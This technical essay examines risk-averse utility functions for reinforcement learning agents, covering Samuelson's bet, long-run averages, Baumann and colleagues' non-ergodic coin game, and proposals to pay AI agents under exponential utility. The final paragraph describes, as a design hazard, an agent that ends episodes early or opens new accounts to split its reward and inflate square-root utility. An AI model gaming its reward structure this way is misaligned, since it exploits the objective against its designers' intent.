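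According to Stefánsson's *Is risk aversion irrational*, Benartzi and Thaler concluded from the proof that refusing the single bet is irrational, whereas Lopes and Rabin thought it so sensible to refuse one bet and accept 100 that they blamed expected utility theory. Stefánsson traces the dispute to a dominance principle, under which someone who would rather not add a bet, whatever the earlier bets bring, should prefer the package without it. Someone who cares about the spread of the whole package can reject this principle, but any agent that maximises E[U(G)] satisfies it. For such an agent, the only open question is whether it refuses the single bet at every level of wealth.

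Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who rejects a single bet might still accept a long sequence of them. The sequence may be worth accepting if the single bet becomes acceptable at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not infinitely bad. Ross argues that accepting long sequences of good bets is consistent with expected utility theory and quite common.

Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, disagrees for utilities whose absolute risk aversion falls as wealth rises. With a constant relative risk aversion of 2, a person needs wealth of at least $401 to accept Samuelson's bet once and $1,103 to accept it 11 times, so somebody too poor to accept one bet would also refuse 11. The second threshold is high largely because 11 losses would cost $1,100 and this utility falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. The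 square root stays finite at zero wealth and has a lower relative risk aversion of ½.

The example of 100 episodes at the start of this section holds whichever side is right. An agent that expects a sure 2 from each of the other 99 episodes expects 198 from them in total. If it counts that 198, it prefers a single gamble to a single sure 2, because the gamble's expected utility is 14.16 and the sure 2's is 14.14. It refuses the gamble only if it leaves the rest of its reward out of the calculation, so accepting all 100 gambles doesn't reverse its preference.

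### Long-run averages

As the number of episodes grows, the square root's aversion to independent gambles fades away. The table gives the certainty equivalent of gambling on 0 or 5 every time, divided by the number of episodes:

| Episodes | Square root of the grand total | Exponential utility of the grand total, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.23 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 1.23 |
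| 100 | 2.49 | 1.23 |
| Limit | 2.50 | 1.23 |

Bäuerle and Rieder prove a general version of the middle column. They study the certainty equivalent per step over an endless task without discounting:

lim (1/n) · U⁻¹(E[U(G_n)])

where G_n is now the total over the first n steps. For a power utility, dividing the total by n divides its certainty equivalent by n, so this equals the limit of U⁻¹(E[U(G_n/n)]). Now suppose that the states under a fixed stationary policy form a positive Harris recurrent process. Roughly, this means that the process keeps returning to the same part of its state space wherever it starts, and spends a stable share of its time in each region. The average G_n/n then settles on the same number in almost every run. A sure number is its own certainty equivalent, so the criterion equals the risk-neutral average for every positive power.

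Bäuerle and Rieder's theorem about the best policy is narrower. It covers costs with a power of at least 1, which is the risk-averse case, and assumes that every stationary policy produces a recurrent process. A stationary policy that is best for a risk-neutral agent is then also best for the risk-averse one. They leave open powers below 1, which for costs mean a risk-seeking agent. The proof uses Jensen's inequality and also works for rewards with a concave power such as the square root. No policy's certainty equivalent can exceed its mean, and for the policy with the best long-run mean, the gap between the two vanishes in the limit.

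They also connect this limit to discounting. If a policy's average reward converges in almost every run, then (1 − γ) times the certainty equivalent of its discounted return approaches the same average as γ approaches 1. Under power utility, a designer can therefore study a very patient agent in place of one that maximises its long-run average. Bäuerle and Rieder contrast this with exponential utility, for which the link fails and risk can still affect the long-run average.

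The recurrence condition excludes the risks that a designer may fear most. Suppose the first step sends the agent, with equal probability, to a region that gives a reward of 4 at every later step or to one that gives none, and the agent can never leave either region. The average reward is then either 4 or 0. Its mean is 2, but its certainty equivalent under square-root utility is 1, however long the task lasts. A robot that can destroy itself faces the same kind of risk.

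A long-run average is also unaffected by anything that happens only once. Losing 1,000 on the first day lowers the average daily reward by 1 after 1,000 days and by 0.001 after a million. An agent that cares only about the limit of this average would be indifferent to the loss, even if its owner cared about it.

### Rewards that grow with the total

In the 100 episodes, earlier winnings don't affect the size of later gambles, but they do when rewards are proportional to what the agent already has. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) use a coin game in which an agent starts with 100. At every toss it gains 50% of its total on heads and loses 40% on tails. The mean total grows by 5% per toss, but one head and one tail together multiply the total by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical run shrinks towards zero.

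Baumann and colleagues call rewards ergodic when the average over many runs equals the average over one long run, which is not the case here. They let the agent choose what fraction of its total to stake and trained it with a standard policy-gradient algorithm. In 100 test runs of 1,000 tosses, the median final total was 0.00025. They then changed the reward to

log(new total) − log(old total)

and the median rose to 5,645. This is the incremental utility reward for logarithmic utility, so the change amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of the final total. The best stake for that objective is 25%.

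When the designer doesn't know how rewards grow, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation from recorded play. They measure how the variance v of the next change depends on the current total u, and define

h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u), taken from 0 to x

The agent's new reward is the change in h. If the typical size of a change in the total is the same at every total, h is a straight line and transforming the reward has no effect. If that size grows in proportion to the total, h behaves like the logarithm. In the coin game, the learned version of h gave a median of about 17,500.

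They also tested the idea on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole and reaching with a robot arm, and changed the length of the pole or arm after training. The transformed agent did slightly better on the first task and was the only one to succeed on the second. This is weak evidence, because there were only five runs each and one simple algorithm for comparison. Neither task involves rewards that multiply, so the better results may come from easier learning and have little to do with long-run growth.

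The main objection to maximising long-run growth is older than this work. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling*, Samuelson (1971) attacks the belief that a strategy with the highest growth rate also comes close to maximising the expected utility of the final total, provided the sequence is long enough. The coin game shows why this is wrong. The table gives exact results after 1,000 tosses for three fixed stakes:

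| Stake | Best for | Median final total | Mean final total | Certainty equivalent under the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Logarithm | 49,800 | 25 million | 1.1 million |
| 50% | Square root | 100 | 5 × 10¹² | 25 million |
| 100% | Mean | Almost 0 | 1.5 × 10²³ | 52 |

An agent with square-root utility should stake 50%, although its typical run then makes no gain. Measured by that utility, the growth-maximising stake is over 20 times worse, and the gap widens with every further toss. Someone who wants a good result in almost every long run should choose the logarithm as their utility function, but repeated betting doesn't require that choice.

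Baumann and colleagues' own results fit this reading. Training on ordinary reward produced a higher mean than training with the logarithm, but the higher mean came from runs too rare to show up in a sample of 100. In 100 runs, the agent trained on ordinary reward had a mean of only 115, against 15,883 for the agent trained with the logarithm. Over a million runs of the first agent's policy, its mean rose to about 48,000.

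### Is it a mistake to react to past reward?

An agent with square-root utility takes a sure 3 over an even chance of 0 or 7 when it has nothing, but gambles when it already has 9. This can look like the sunk-cost error, in which people let money they can't recover influence a decision. For example, someone might sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive, even though the ticket costs the same whether they stay or leave.

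The agent's past reward affects what it is choosing between. After the 9, it chooses between a total of 12 and an even chance of 9 or 16, and the total is what the designer values. The philosopher Lara Buchak similarly says, in a passage that Stefánsson quotes, that one cannot fully describe taking a bet without knowing what the agent already holds.

We can test for the difference between the two cases by comparing an agent that starts with 9 to one that earns 9 through a long series of risky steps. If both have the same options and the same utility of the total, they should make the same choice. An agent that gambled only because it had worked hard for its 9, or because it wanted to win back an earlier loss, would fail the test.

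The complaint is stronger when past reward can no longer be used, as with food that spoils overnight, or when the designer values each unit equally. If a rescue robot has saved 50 people, saving the next one should count just as much, but a concave utility of the total number saved would give that rescue less value. The problem in this case is the concave utility function, and leaving the first 50 rescues out of the total would only hide it.

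### Setting and resetting the total

The designer also has to choose the agent's starting total. Under the square root, this number is a second control on risk aversion. An even chance of 0 or 5 is worth 1.25 to an agent starting from 0, 2.37 from 10 and 2.48 from 100. The same trained rule can therefore be cautious in a new account and almost risk-neutral in an old one.

Users and designers may want utility taken over different totals. The philosopher Thoma distinguishes an artificial agent's individual user from higher-level parties such as its designer, distributor or regulator, and argues that the two viewpoints lead to different recommendations about risk. A user who relies on an agent for one large investment has good reason to want it to be cautious. A company responsible for a million similar investments would do better overall if each agent were nearly risk-neutral, provided the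 outcomes are independent. They may well not be, because copies of one model can all make the same mistake at once.

Recent proposals for risk-averse AI agents mostly avoid the problem by choosing exponential utility. Forethought counts future payments as part of an AI's wealth, so the total covers the AI's whole future and never resets. Dhoot and colleagues apply exponential utility to the resources the agent controls, and point out that a trainer can then grade an answer without knowing what the agent already has or expects to receive.

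This independence holds only for wealth that the gamble does not put at risk. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote Forethought's proposal, notes in an online comment that an AI with λ = 0.01 and $500 is already 99.3% of the way to its maximum utility. It would refuse any plan with a 0.7% chance of losing the $500, however large the bonus for success. With $100 at stake instead, it would accept a risk of up to about 37% for a large enough bonus. If the AI could not lose the $500, the money would not affect its choice. A developer who pays such an AI therefore has to decide both how much to pay and how much of the payment the AI can lose.

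Forethought also asks whose resources count, since many copies of a model can run at once. If each copy cares about payments to the others as much as about its own, the developer could secure the cooperation of all of them by paying a single copy about 10 cents a day. If each cares only about its own payment, the developer needs to pay every copy. Forethought recommends paying every copy because this works in both cases and is still cheap.

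Resets need particular care when the utility is not exponential. With a square-root utility, a return of 100 in one episode has a utility of 10, but a return of 25 in each of four episodes has a total utility of 20. An agent that can end an episode early or open a new account would therefore gain by splitting its reward, even if its total reward fell somewhat. The designer should keep the reset out of the agent's control and place it where reward stops carrying over, such as the end of a day for food that spoils or the end of a budget year for money that the agent must hand back.
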